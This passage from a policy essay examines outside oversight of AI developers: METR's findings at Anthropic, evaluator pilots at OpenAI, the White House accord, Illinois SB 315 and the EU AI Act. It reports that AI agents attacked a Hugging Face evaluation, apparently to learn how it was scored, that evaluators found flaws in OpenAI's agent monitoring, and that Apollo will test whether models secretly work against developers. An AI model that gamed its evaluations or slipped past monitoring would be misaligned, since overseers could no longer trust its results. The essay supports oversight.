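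Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report from Anthropic on how it measures up to its own policy.

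Anthropic therefore judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. McCandlish is also one of the founders who together control most stockholder votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is better placed to act on METR's finding. Its trustees can request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and can replace the directors they elected if those directors ignore a serious warning.

### What evaluators have done at OpenAI

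METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. In a report published in August 2026, METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. The investigation focused on the agents' behaviour, so it did not determine whether anyone had warned OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

From July 21 to August 11, each group also sent one researcher to OpenAI to try out an embedded evaluation. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot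 review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose where OpenAI had made redactions.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what an evaluation needs. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

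Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. That criticism seems fair, because OpenAI tailors access to each assessment, whereas an employee can investigate a concern that nobody had planned for.

Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects the company from rumours. When the question is about a model, Apollo can often run its own test instead. The restriction matters more for governance, because if an employee says that an executive told the team to keep a result from the board, there may be nothing to test.

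Staff may also be reluctant to talk since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues feared investigators would search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check it too. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure management fixed any problems, according to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump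 and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Most of the accord concerns controls on models, but the board committee is a governance structure. Directors who heard directly from the outside auditor would depend less on the chief executive's account. However, the accord is voluntary, and it doesn't name a common auditor or set a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". A signatory could choose a lenient evaluator, appoint friendly directors to the committee and still claim to have complied with the accord.

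OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. Anthropic had announced its plan for evaluators before it signed. Google DeepMind and Meta have taken part in pilot risk assessments with METR, but neither has announced an arrangement like Anthropic's. The signatories acknowledged in the accord that lawmakers might eventually want to write these steps into law.

### Which laws reach a governance change

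Illinois has already done so in part with SB 315, which requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must know about AI safety and have no financial interest in the company. The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Within 30 days, the public and the state get a summary and a redacted report, according to the software vendor Carahsoft.

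Lawyers disagree about what the auditor will check. DLA Piper (2026) reads the law as limiting the audit to the section on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a wider audit of the developer's duties under the act and its internal controls. On the wider reading, the auditor would also check Illinois's required anonymous channel for staff concerns, and whether the channel's quarterly summaries reach the directors. This would make it harder for a leader to hide that the board was being kept uninformed.

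| Rule | What it does | Does it reach governance changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly audits from 2028 | Yes, if a leader ignores the published framework; no, if the company properly adopts a weaker one |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Requires a safety framework and incident reports, but no audit | Only through what the framework promises |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Would let approved private bodies certify developers | Only if the certification standards cover governance |
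| California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | Would make AI auditors enrol with the state | No, it regulates the auditors |
| EU AI Act | Lets the European Commission investigate, restrict models and impose fines | Mostly models, with some duties for boards under a code of practice |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let developers decide whether to get outside audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, would have strengthened the market for auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. As introduced, SB 813 offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

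An Illinois auditor should catch the change at Tarnbrook, where the chief executive ignored a rule that stayed in the published framework. If the board had instead deleted the rule through the proper procedure and published the new text, the company would pass the audit. The audit also requires only "substantial" compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so a company might pass despite one or two missing signatures.

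The European Commission has stronger powers, which took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, and it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $70 billion in turnover could be fined up to $2.1 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

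These powers apply to models on the European market. The Commission can demand that OpenAI withdraw a dangerous model, but the AI Act does not let it reinstate a director or restore a committee's veto. The EU's code of practice deals more directly with governance. According to Gomez and colleagues, developers who sign it must make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that the company manages its most serious risks adequately. A leader who cut the board out of that work would give the Commission a reason to ask for documents.

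### How the overseers compare with Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI developers need something similar. In their view, an overseer must be able to make binding decisions, have funding the company cannot take back, control its own membership and publish its reasons. METR and the Illinois auditors each meet only some of these conditions.

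| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Illinois's auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decisions | No | No, though the state can enforce the law |
| Secure funding | Largely: donors pay METR, but it needs Anthropic's access to do the work | Partly: the developer must pay for an audit every year, but could replace a critical auditor |
| Control of membership | METR chooses its staff, but Anthropic chose METR | The developer chooses, within rules on competence and conflicts |
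| Published reasons | Yes, with redactions that METR can dispute | Yes, in a summary and a redacted report |

The Oversight Board's record suggests that power to bind the company would solve less than it seems to, although the lack of it looks like the most serious failure. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions on whether posts stay up, which Meta has to obey, and more than 300 recommendations, which Meta can refuse. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. The Board's binding power covers only individual posts, so it cannot veto a change in who controls Meta.

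Giving METR a veto would also create a regulator that no voter or court had approved. A duty to reply would be easier to justify. Yoshino and Lemos want companies to respond publicly to recommendations as well as binding decisions. Anthropic could promise to answer each METR finding within 30 days. If that promise had been in place on November 5, Anthropic would have had to state by early December whether it had crossed its own threshold.

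They also criticised Anthropic's trust for its trustees' one-year terms, the stockholders' power to override it and its secrecy, though Anthropic has since published the trust agreement.

### Cost, speed, secrecy and capture

Evaluators are too few for the work. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, replied that banks get whole teams backed by decades of experience, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Outside reviews also take up the time of a developer's safety staff, who must find documents and give interviews.

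Audits can also delay a release. Schuett concedes that an internal auditor might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months, after OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work. He thinks such a delay could also benefit the company, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Governance reviews need not delay a release, because an auditor can check who approved the last one while engineers prepare the next.

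A better objection is that an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor or have it stolen. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Facts about governance are much less sensitive than model designs, so developers should give up the right to redact them.

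Capture is harder to rule out, because a developer may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it. METR's November reports are evidence against capture in its own case. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had most to lose from bad news, METR published a finding that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold. Other evaluators may be less bold, especially if they depend on the developer's fees.

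A mission guardian, rather than management, could choose the evaluators. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If it put 5% of that into a fund that the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled, the trustees would have $10 million a year to hire evaluators, renew their contracts and have them assess governance as well as models. The chief executive could not then replace evaluators whose reports he disliked.
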